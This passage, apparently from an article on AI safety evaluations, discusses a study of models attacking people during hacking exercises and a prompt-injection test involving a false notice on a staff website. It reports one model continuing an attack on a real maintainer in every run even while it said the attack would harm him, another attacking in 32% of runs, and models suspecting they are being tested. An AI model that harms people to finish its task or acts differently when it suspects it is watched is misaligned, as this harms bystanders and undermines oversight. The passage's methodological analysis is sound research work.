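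The two models scored zero for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected or met practical obstacles, so it might do worse where an attack was easier. Opus 5.5's zero is more reassuring because it usually reasoned that an attack was outside the task or harmful.

But the newer Claude models also suspected much more often that the exercise was a test of their behavior. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. So Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the later models are better behaved or better at recognising tests. Opus 5.5's zero came from 300 runs, which would give a one-sided upper bound of about 1% if the runs were independent. If the model behaves differently when it doesn't suspect a test, that bound doesn't apply to ordinary use, and more runs of the same exercises wouldn't change that.

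Suspicion can also raise the rate, because a model that thinks the people and websites are imaginary may see no harm in attacking them. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% rate may overstate what it would do on the real internet. Models can make this mistake outside tests too, as Mythos 5 did when it described a real maintainer as simulated.

Asking a model what it would do is not a reliable substitute for watching it work. In a replay of the original incident, the researchers gave Mythos 5 up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When they asked directly, the model usually said that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every run with all 16 pieces.

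This evidence has only limited bearing on prompt injection. Mythos 5 chose a harmful way to complete its own task, whereas an injected agent follows an outsider's instructions. A model could be prone to one and resistant to the other. Järviniemi and colleagues also warn that they studied only hacking exercises and have no evidence about other situations. Their rates are therefore no evidence of how often Mythos 5 or Opus 5.5 would obey the false notice on the staff website.

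The measurement problem does carry over, because injection tests can also contain clues that they are tests. Saban's sites are mock-ups, and his planted web addresses end in ".test", a suffix reserved for testing. An agent that noticed this might become more careful, or it might treat leaking an imaginary staff number as harmless. His results don't show whether either happened.

Whether a low rate carries over also depends on what made the agent suspicious. If the notice itself looked like an attack, the agent may be just as suspicious of a similar notice on a real site, but if the website looked fake, that protection will disappear in real use. A team could tell these causes apart by putting the same notice on an obvious mock-up and on a convincing copy of the real staff website, with the task and page layout unchanged. The notice would have to work at least occasionally on one of them,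 because two zeros would not show which cause was responsible.
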